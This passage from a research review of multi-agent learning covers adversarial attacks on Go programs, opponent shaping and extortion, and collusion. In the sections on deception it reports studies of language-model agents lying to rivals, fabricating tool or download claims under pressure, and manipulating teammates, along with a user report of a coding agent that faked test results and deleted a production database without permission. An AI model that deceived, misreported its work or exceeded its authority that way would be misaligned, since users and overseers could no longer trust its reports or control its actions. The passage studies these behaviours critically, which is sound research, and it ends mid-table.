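The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project, adds that the 65 per cent win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, and that the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning at 4,096 positions. But each defence generalised poorly. The final victim of the nine-round race beat all eight earlier attackers but still lost to a new version of the same trick, which a human would find no harder to stop than the old one.

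Over the nine-round race, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the victims' additional training to defend against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the victims from new ones, if attackers took less computing power to train. Because the transformer failed too, they suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only meets opponents with its own blind spots. Training in a league with dedicated exploiters, as AlphaStar did, might help, but they did not test it. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how KataGo would fare after more years of training against attacks.

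Language models may be easier to harden in this way. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and the defender's resistance to planted instructions rose fairly steadily on tests held out from training. However, some of the attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks, and in Go, only freshly trained attackers revealed how much the defences had missed.

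### When hurting the victim costs the attacker something

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward automatically minimises the victim's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, point out that most real games break this link, for example by penalising both players for a draw or by giving points along the way. Their attacker maximises

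V_attacker − V_victim

where each V is the expected total of one player's future rewards. The attacker has to know the victim's rewards as well as its own, and it learns a separate estimate of each total. Guo, Wu and colleagues derived an update that, in theory, never reduces the difference. They tried it in four games with simulated bodies and in StarCraft II, and it won more often overall than the method of Gleave and colleagues.

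Training an attacker on the difference between its own reward and its opponent's can help, for example, in Bansal and colleagues' version of Sumo, where each wrestler receives the same penalty for a draw as for a loss. The difference is 2,000 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2,000 for a loss, so an attacker that cannot yet win still learns something from holding out for a draw.

Like an agent rewarded for its lead, such an attacker puts a weight of −1 on the victim's reward, so it will accept any loss if the victim loses more. Suppose the victim plays tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating first and then copying the attacker's last move, with rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A patient attacker that maximizes its own reward should cooperate, and earns about 300 points in 100 rounds. An attacker that maximizes its lead, and counts early rewards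 for more than late ones, defects from the first round on. It gains a lead of 4 points in the first round, never extends it, and finishes with 103 points.

In a mixed-motive game, training an attacker to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's shows how badly a hostile opponent could hurt the victim. Training it to maximise only its own reward better predicts what a selfish opponent would do, and such an opponent may well leave some of the victim's weaknesses unexploited. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses a hostile attacker to make walking robots sturdier. The attacker is rewarded for the robot's falls and other safety failures as well as for the robot's lost reward, because a strictly zero-sum attacker can stay weak and prepare the robot only for weak attacks.

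Victims from mixed-motive games may also be easier to exploit. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) argues this for games in which both players can gain, because agents there may have learned to cooperate in ways that a new opponent can abuse. An agent that has only met cooperators and always cooperates gets nothing against a defector, which gets 4 points every round.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

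A victim that adjusts to its opponent would stop cooperating with such a defector, but an opponent can also steer a victim that adjusts. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let a player who remembers only the last round demand a fixed, unequal share of the gains from cooperation.

Take rewards of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The extorter wants its gain over mutual defection to be three times its opponent's. After each round it compares its own gain with three times the other's and changes its behaviour by 1/26 of the difference:

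| Last round (extorter, opponent) | Rewards | Own gain − 3 × other's gain | Extorter cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each probability starts from what the extorter has just done (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) and adds the difference divided by 26. The extorter's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall for ever, so over a long game these changes average out to zero. The differences in the third column must then average zero too, which means that

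extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

whatever the opponent does. An opponent can only choose a point on this line:

| Opponent cooperates | Extorter's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The opponent does best by always cooperating, even though the extorter still defects in 4 rounds out of 11. The extorter then earns 2.73 more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, while the opponent earns only 0.91 more. An opponent that repeats whatever raises its own score therefore learns to cooperate. With a factor of 1 instead of 3, both players gain equally, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy can then be viewed as tit-for-tat.

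Extortion fails against an opponent that doesn't give in. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal, while the extorter's rule keeps its own gain above 1 at three times its opponent's, so both end up with 1 when they meet. Two extorters also end up with 1 each. Refusing to submit lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 per round but lowers the extorter's by 2.73, so an extorter that is still learning has more reason to change than its opponent does. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes such "unbending" strategies to bring about fairness. The player that stops adapting first has the advantage, like a driver in Chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel.

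People can be extorted too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies. When the games were long and the players knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half of the extorting programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extorters are harder to discipline when the more competitive player receives a bonus, which is consistent with the effect of rewarding agents for being ahead.

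### Shaping what an opponent learns

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies with algebra, but a learning agent can find similar ones if it takes account of how its opponent learns, an approach called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner updates its policy to raise its reward against the opponent's current policy, while a LOLA learner updates its policy to raise its reward after the opponent has taken one learning step in response.

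Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two policies, and V1 and V2 the players' expected rewards. If each policy has only one such number, the rule as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes it becomes

θ1 ← θ1 + δ·∂V1/∂θ1 + δη·(∂V1/∂θ2)·(∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

where δ is the learner's own step size and η is the step size it expects of its opponent. The first two terms on the right are ordinary learning. In the last term, ∂V1/∂θ2 is how much player 1 would gain if player 2 changed its policy, and ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2 is how much player 1 can alter player 2's incentive to make that change.

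A small model shows how this works in the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 3, 4, 0 and 1. Player 2 is an ordinary learner that cooperates in a share y of rounds. Player 1 returns a share a of that cooperation and otherwise defects, so their average rewards are

V1 = 3y + 1 − a·y and V2 = 3a·y + 1 − y.

Returning cooperation lowers player 1's immediate reward, so an ordinary learner reduces a. Once a falls below 1/3, player 2 earns more by defecting, and both end up with 1. A LOLA learner adds 3η·(3 − a) to its incentive to return cooperation. Where learning comes to rest depends on η:

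| Expected step size η | Share returned, a | Player 2's cooperation, y | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary learner) | below 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 3.13 | 1 |
| 1/7 | 2/3 | 1 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 1/6 or more | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a large expected step, player 1 reciprocates fully, returning all cooperation. With a smaller one, it returns just enough to keep player 2 cooperating and takes most of the gain. Player 1 earns more in the middle rows than in the last. A shaper that planned for the final outcome, not just the next learning step, would set *a* slightly above 1/3 and collect almost 3.67, leaving player 2 with little more than 1. Extortion therefore earns the most against an opponent that only follows its own reward. Reciprocity becomes attractive when the opponent can shape in return, because two extorters get nothing from each other.

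In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, both players used LOLA and learned something close to tit-for-tat, even though each cared only about its own reward. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which builds on LOLA, describes the agents as very likely to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection. Foerster and colleagues call the term for the opponent's learning step crucial to this result.

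LOLA is less reliable when its picture of the opponent is wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent takes the other for an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA, and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt. Chicken makes the danger plain. Let p and q be the two drivers' probabilities of going straight, with rewards of 3 each if both swerve, 4 and 1 if one goes straight, and 0 if they crash. LOLA changes p in proportion to

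1 − 2q + 4η·(1 + p).

If η is above 1/4, this is positive whatever the other driver does, so a LOLA driver always learns to go straight. An ordinary learner responds by learning to swerve, so the LOLA driver gets 4 and its opponent gets 1. Two LOLA drivers both learn to go straight and crash every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the same rule can produce reciprocity.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. Such agents can adapt by keeping notes on earlier games, as the Claude agents did in the orchard, without any change to their networks. A shaper could exploit this by ensuring that an opponent's notes record only failed attempts to resist.

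### Answering defection with tit-for-tat or fines

Tit-for-tat limits both kinds of exploitation. A fixed opponent can take advantage of it for one round before it responds, and an extorter gains nothing from it. In a game with many steps, however, there is no single move to copy. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich instead trained two complete policies, one that cooperates fully and one that defects. According to Foerster and colleagues, the finished agent switches between the two to give its partner a reason to cooperate.

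Designers have to build in this learned tit-for-tat, whereas LOLA agents can learn to reciprocate by themselves. The strategy also depends on recognising defection correctly. In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, if two tit-for-tat players each make occasional mistakes, every mistake sets off a run of retaliation that only another mistake can change. Over a long game they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2 points a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. Players can avoid much of this loss by forgiving some defections. With these rewards, a patient partner still has a reason to cooperate as long as the player forgives fewer than two defections in three.

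With fines, an agent can punish one partner without withdrawing cooperation from everyone. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a second network that learns which of another agent's possible actions would hurt the first agent most. If the other agent takes an action that the network rates as more harmful than average, the first agent can impose a fine, which is larger for more harmful actions. The fine reduces the reward of both the target and the punisher. If past fines have not reduced a target's defections, the agent punishes that target less often.

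In a five-player public goods game, each player can put 1 into a pot, which is tripled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its 1 and loses 0.4. If all four others fine a defector, contributing is the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1. In training, agents cooperated fully when the fine was 0.3 or more, at every cost to the punisher that was tested (up to 1.4). When the fine was 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

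Tang and colleagues then tested four games played on grids. The Coin Game, for example, gives an agent 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is of the partner's colour. The table shows the group's total reward with the complete method and with each part removed:

| Game | Full fine and its cost to the punisher | Complete method | Untrained harm detector | Punishes every detected defection |
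|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The method did better than LOLA, which improved behaviour in the Coin Game but didn't stop agents from taking each other's coins. Most of the benefit comes from recognising harm. Punishing less often after fines fail makes almost no difference if all agents use the method, because they soon stop defecting and few fines are needed. It helps more against opponents that defect regardless, because the agent wastes fewer fines on them.

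These totals leave out the fines and the payoff agents gave up to impose them, so they overstate how well the agents did while learning. Tang and colleagues also set each fine to outweigh the gain from defecting, which requires knowing that gain. The agents punish by a built-in rule, so they never decide whether to leave punishment to others. In the public goods game, imposing a full fine lowered the punisher's payoff by 0.7, while one extra contribution raised it by only 0.6, so a selfish agent might well let the other four do the punishing.

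In mixed-motive games, the harm detector may classify ordinary competition as defection, because it scores an action by how much it harms the punisher. In Gathering, for example, the punisher may penalize a rival for taking the nearest apple.

Punishing less often when fines don't work also gives a stubborn opponent something to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, Tang and colleagues' formula cuts the probability of punishment to one in ten after eleven periods, and the probability keeps falling. That saves the punisher money if the opponent can't learn. But an opponent that can learn, and is patient enough to keep defecting through the early fines, would eventually face almost no fines. Tang and colleagues tested their method against fixed rules and ordinary learners, but not against an opponent trained to outlast it.

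## Deception when interests partly conflict

Agents that exchange messages can deceive each other, which means giving another agent a false picture so that it acts in the deceiver's favour. Deception by words alone works best in mixed-motive games, because partners with identical interests have no reason to lie, and an agent has no reason to believe a speaker whose interests are wholly opposed to its own. Agents can also use deception to hide a broken price agreement or disguise sabotage.

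### How much a biased sender can credibly reveal

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how conflict limits honest communication. In their model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, which costs nothing and which the receiver cannot check, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. A student thesis, *Richer Cheap Talk*, uses a version with these payoffs:

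U_S = −(a − (v + b))² and U_R = −(a − v)²

Here v is the fact, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a is the receiver's action, and b is the sender's bias. For example, a contractor knows that a job will cost v, and a client sets the budget a. The client wants the budget to equal the cost, and the contractor wants it to be b higher. The opposed part of their payoffs is b·(a − v) − b²/2, so the amount that a given budget increase shifts from the client's payoff to the contractor's in this part is proportional to the bias.

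Suppose b is 0.1 and the client believes any figure it receives. The contractor then adds 0.1 to the true cost. A client that notices this subtracts 0.1, the contractor adds more, and exact figures stop meaning anything. A coarser message can survive, however. Let the contractor report only "low" for jobs that cost less than x and "high" for the rest. The client then budgets the average of the reported range, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. A contractor whose job costs exactly x must be indifferent between these two budgets, so the one it would like, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

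x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3 and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. A contractor whose job costs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly reports "low". Three credible messages would require a bias below 1/12. The dividing point reaches 0 at a bias of 1/4, because even the contractor with the cheapest job then does at least as well by reporting "high". *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an online tutorial, describes the same decline in the number of credible messages. The last column below compares the client's average squared error with its error when it receives no message.

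| Bias b | Most messages that can be credible | Dividing points | Reduction in the client's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

In these equilibria, the client knows how the contractor chooses its messages and allows for it, so the conflict makes the messages less informative but the client is not deceived. There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, and learning agents could settle there even when their interests nearly coincide. A lie can succeed only if the receiver trusts the sender more than it should, perhaps because it has stopped learning or has only met honest senders.

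Occasional checks can restore honesty. If the client believes exact figures, a contractor with bias b gains at most b² by exaggerating. If the client checks a share q of reports and charges a fine F for each false one it finds, the contractor does best by telling the truth whenever q·F is at least b². With a bias of 0.1 and one report in ten checked, a fine of 0.1 is enough. At that rate of checking, doubling the bias quadruples the fine needed.

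### Trusting listeners and listeners that learn

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team of agents to maximise the sum of its members' rewards in small grid worlds. The agents had to cover as much ground as possible or find routes to their goals. Each agent encoded its observations as a list of numbers and sent it to its neighbours, which used it to choose their moves. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it to maximise only its own reward. They froze the other agents' policies, so those agents could not learn to stop relying on the newcomer's messages.

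The newcomer's learning rule reinforced messages that led the other agents to act in ways that raised the newcomer's reward. The newcomer learned to manipulate the team and earned significantly more than the cooperative agents. To interpret its messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an honest agent's observations from that agent's messages. This let them compare what the newcomer reported with what it had observed.

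Misleading messages emerged when agents drew their rewards from a limited pool or competed for the same resources. For example, if each patch of ground rewards only the first agent to cover it, a false report that keeps a teammate away leaves more for the sender. Agents in Gathering fire the beam for the same reason. The team was frozen, like the victims of adversarial policies, so the experiment measures how much an agent can gain by lying to listeners that never adapt. A team that kept learning could discount the newcomer's messages, but if it could not tell which member was lying, it would have to discount honest messages too.

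In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of agents with conflicting goals in a simplified model of New York. The 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations, while the 100 "Red" agents were assigned to talk them into routes past billboards. No agent knew which side another was on, so Blue agents had to judge whether to trust what they were told. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and both sides trained repeatedly on records of their encounters.

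| Blue agents | Before training | Run 8 | Run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached their destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Visited a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Followed a Red agent's suggestion to go to a billboard | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Followed a Blue agent's suggestion to go somewhere safe | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Agents in the run with the most arrivals made as many billboard visits as the untrained agents. Run 8 had the fewest visits, but the improvement was only eight agents out of 150. Blue agents rejected nearly all advice, good or bad, which is close to the equilibrium in which messages carry no information. Training made them somewhat more willing to follow good advice without making them much easier to fool in a single exchange.

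Persistent Red agents seem to have been more successful. Blue agents with one Red contact visited a billboard in 56.6 per cent of cases, compared with 94.8 per cent for those with several. Sinha and colleagues report that 84.6 per cent of Blue agents that rejected a first bad suggestion gave in later. These figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion, because any visit to a billboard counts, even one on the agent's own route. An agent that wanders for longer also has more time to meet Red agents and to pass billboards by accident.

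### Lying without permission

The Red agents were instructed to mislead others, but language models also make false claims when their instructions don't mention deception. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two models compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each bidder received a private profile of its true skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner using only what the bidders wrote, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared their claims with the profiles. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet the requirements.

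The bidders' default instructions were to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. A second version allowed them to misrepresent themselves if it helped them win. In another experiment, a bidder reviewed one session, rewrote its instructions once and bid again. The table gives the share of sessions in which the first bidder made at least one false claim, and the share of contracts it won.

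| Model | False claims, default | False claims, lying allowed | False claims, default after rewrite | Contracts won, default before and after rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 94% | 94% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 92% | 92% | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 94% | 92% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 98% | 6% → 48% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 90% | 90% | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 94% | 96% | 4% → 36% |

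Permission to lie and the rewrite each added 4 to 8 percentage points to a deception rate that was already 84 to 94 per cent, so most of the deception was present from the start. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a single rewrite cannot show that it is stable over generations.

The rise in contracts won is also weaker evidence than it looks. The figures before the rewrite come from single-round bidding, in which the client almost never chose either bidder, even though it was instructed to name a winner. In separate multi-round debates, the client nearly always chose one of the two. A change in format could therefore explain part of the rise. Ying and colleagues also report the share of turns that contained a falsehood. In a one-turn session this should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but for Qwen the two figures are 52 and 88 per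 cent, so it is unclear what the per-turn figure measures.

In a comparison on ten scenarios, with lying allowed throughout, Gemini won every contract when it rewrote its strategy under guidance to be honest. This complicates the claim that deception wins. But it is weak evidence of how well truthful bidders would do, because Gemini and Kimi made between 5.3 and 5.4 false claims per session under that guidance, compared with roughly 3.7 without guidance.

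Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied declarations of intent in a sustainability game played by twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini. The agents built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours to take production capacity, and depended on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers misled the agents by telling them that green industry could restore it. Agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did.

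Agents' announcements were false 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. In most of the false announcements, agents threatened an attack that they didn't carry out, or named one target and attacked another. Naming the wrong target doubled with permission, from 17 to 34 per cent of announcements. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4 to 2 per cent.

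Some of these agents may have changed their minds, since a planned target may have bought more arms or lost everything to another attacker by the next turn. Any mismatch between announcement and action counted as a lie. The researchers could have separated lies from abandoned plans by having each agent privately record its plan when it made its announcement. Permission to lie would still matter, because there is no obvious reason it should make plans change more often.

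Some agents also saw a record of how often each neighbour had kept its word. These agents made false announcements about as often overall but broke promises of peace less often, and the share of games in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero. Such a record lets a listener distrust one neighbour while still believing the others, which is difficult for Blue agents that cannot identify their advisers. Lying did not always harm the group. Without these records, games that allowed lying had more attacks but also a higher survival rate, 40 per cent compared with 26 per cent in games that did not.

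### What agents learn from winning an audience

These language models lied before anyone trained them to win, so the sustainability game is not evidence that competition teaches deception, and the bidding experiment is only weak evidence. El and Zou (2025) tested that claim directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

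GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source did not support. These are the results for text feedback on items that the models had not seen in training:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
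| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Qwen's social media posts had both the largest relative increase in false claims and the largest gain in popularity. Elsewhere, false claims and success were less closely related. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches did almost no better than before (50.1 per cent), yet false claims in them rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. The widely quoted figures of a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and 14 per cent more deceptive marketing come from two separately trained versions of Llama.

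Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulated readers were a usable guide to human preferences. But El and Zou did not test whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. Livelier writing may appeal to readers and also leave more room for false claims.

It is also unclear how much competition with a rival contributes to the exaggeration. During training, both messages came from the same model, and the losing message served only as the less popular option. The conflict that matters here is between the writer, which is rewarded for being chosen, and readers, who want accurate information, so a single seller rewarded for each sale might learn to exaggerate in the same way. Training one copy of the model against a rival and another on sales alone would show how much competition adds.

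### Separating training, instructions and habit

False claims in a competitive game can come from training that rewarded winning, a role or instruction that encouraged deception, or a habit the model already had. The newcomer in Blumenkamp and Prorok's team learned to mislead through training, since the original team had no reason to mislead. The Red agents' role encouraged deception. In the bidding arena and the sustainability game, the default rates of deception reflect both the models' earlier habits and the competitive task. Asking a model to defeat a rival can itself encourage deception, even if the request doesn't mention lying.

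An experiment can separate the effects of habit, instructions and training on deception by changing one at a time. To measure habit, researchers would count the false claims a model makes before fine-tuning, on an ordinary task with no rival and no prompt to deceive. They would then add a rival, a role or permission to lie, keeping the facts of the task the same, to measure the effect of the instructions. To isolate training, they would fine-tune one copy of the model on messages that won and another on the same number of messages picked at random, then give both the original task. The second copy is necessary because fine-tuning on anything can change how often a model makes things up. El and Zou compared their fine-tuned models only with models that had not been fine-tuned, so they cannot fully separate the effect of rewarding wins from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

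*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to distinguish habitual deception from induced deception. It has 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts and tools. One version was neutral, while the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or conflicting goals. In one kind of task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the researchers check whether the agent claims to have downloaded it. A language model judged the records and agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a sample of 100. The table gives the rates of deception for three of the nine models, with the neutral version first.

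| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |

Models deceive both out of habit and in response to inducement, and the balance varies widely between models. In long tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived far more often than Grok 4.5 without inducement, but less often with it, so testing only one condition would give the wrong ranking for the other. None of these tasks is a contest between agents. The results therefore show that models respond to inducements in general, but the effect of a rival has not yet been measured in the same way.

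### Does role-play in artificial games count?

One objection to the language-model experiments is that the models are role-playing. Their training data include many stories and games in which bidders bluff and generals deceive, and a model that recognises such a scene may imitate those characters. If so, it might behave quite differently when a company asks it to handle a real bid.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. In one of the self-assessments that Ying and colleagues collected, Kimi admitted giving misleading information but called it "bluffing", a standard practice in bargaining. Permission to lie raised the rate of false announcements in the sustainability game by 21 percentage points, so the agents' honesty depended heavily on what they thought the rules allowed. False claims appeared in at least 84 per cent of single-round bidding sessions, but in less than 3 per cent of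 the sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. The models and tasks differ too, but a rate from a game designed to give bidders a reason to misrepresent themselves does not predict the rate in everyday sales work.

The objection that models deceive because they are asked to play a deceptive role is less convincing for some studies. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful in ordinary copywriting tasks, but their false claims still mostly increased with training. Xu and colleagues found that inducements made all nine models deceive more in tasks modelled on 28 professional fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. These tasks didn't assign a deceptive role and always allowed an honest answer, though they were simulations and a model may have recognised them as tests.

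Evidence from deployed systems is much thinner. Xu and colleagues cite a user of the coding platform Replit, who reported in 2025 that its agent had fabricated data and test results to hide failures and had deleted a production database without authorisation. This accusation arose from ordinary work rather than a game, but no rival was involved, and a single user's report cannot show how common such behaviour is. Researchers could test the role-play explanation more directly by giving models the same bids with and without signs that they are in a game. For example, they could tell one group that a real customer will hold their company to every promise. If false claims persisted in that group, role-play could not explain them.

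## Alliances and price collusion among competitors

Rivals can have a reason to cooperate when someone else loses out. In a three-player contest, two players can share the prize and leave the third with nothing. In a market, every seller gains if all of them keep their prices high, while customers pay more. These arrangements are unstable because once one partner has kept its side of the deal, another can often gain more by breaking its promise.

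### Two against one

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies alliances in games where the players divide a fixed prize. Subtracting an equal share of the prize from each player's reward makes such a game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices. In two of the paper's examples, one player always chooses A, while two learners choose between A and B. If all three make the same choice, each gets a third of the prize. If one player's choice differs from the other two, those two split the prize in Matching, while the player who differs takes it all in Odd One Out.

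| Learners' choices | Learners' rewards in Matching | Learners' rewards in Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| First A, second B | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

In Matching, the learners would do best by allying, with both choosing B to shut out the stubborn player. But if a learner expects its partner to choose B with probability y, choosing B earns it y/2 on average, while choosing A earns y/2 + (1 − y)/3, which is more unless the partner is certain to choose B. This incentive to choose A is called fear in the study of social dilemmas, and in the simulations both learners ended up choosing A. In Odd One Out, if the partner chooses A with probability y, A earns y/3 and B earns y. Both learners therefore choose B out of greed, and the stubborn player collects the whole prize. If each learner had chosen A three times in four, they would have averaged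 3/8 each.

Such dilemmas are common, at least in very small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random and found that a stubborn third player could create a dilemma for the other two in 54 per cent of them. Only 12 per cent of these dilemmas also met the condition that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The learners failed to form an alliance in both Matching, which meets this condition, and Odd One Out, which does not.

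A longer game, Gifting, looks more like trade. Each of three players starts with five chips and must give one to another player or throw one away on each turn. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied players share the prize. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets a third of the prize. Two players who exchange chips get half each, but either would do better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back. Independent learners soon stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give chips to the program.

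Hughes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can adapt to reciprocity but cannot create it from nothing. Their experiments support this for independent learners, but LOLA learners developed something close to tit-for-tat by themselves.

The researchers then let agents sign contracts. At every step, each agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents' offers matched, the environment forced both to take the agreed actions. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shared the prize and shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for a place in the winning pair and threw away fewer chips.

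Binding contracts remove the need for trust, so Hughes and colleagues also tested contracts that agents could break for a penalty. An agent that signed had six steps to fulfil the contract and otherwise lost 1, as much as the entire prize. Agents still formed pairs, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. Getting them to sign was difficult because untrained agents break many contracts by accident and learn to avoid the penalty by never signing. During training, the researchers therefore often pushed pairs of agents to make matching offers, until the agents had learned that they could keep a contract and profit from it.

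Contracts stop a partner from cheating, but the excluded player can still make one of the partners a better offer. Suppose any two of three players can take a prize of 1 and divide it as they like. If two of them split it equally, the third can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, so both the third player and the one who accepts are better off. No division is safe from such offers, because every pair would already have to hold the whole prize. Adding the three pairs' holdings counts each player's share twice, so the shares would have to total at least 3/2, but they total only 1.

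### How patient a cartel has to be

A price cartel can include every seller, which leaves no rival outside to bid for a partner. Each member can still cheat, however. Suppose n sellers with equal costs offer the same product, and customers always buy from the cheapest. At an agreed high price, the sellers together earn M per round, or M/n each. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes almost all of M in that round. Suppose the others respond by selling at cost for ever, so that nobody earns anything again. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement pays if

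(M/n)·(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

M cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the markup. The threat is also credible, because a seller gains nothing by charging more than cost while its rivals sell at cost.

A temporary price war can be enough to deter a seller from undercutting the cartel. The last column of the table shows how long the price war must last if the seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and the cartel resumes afterwards.

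| Sellers | Lowest discount factor, permanent price war | Shortest sufficient price war at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
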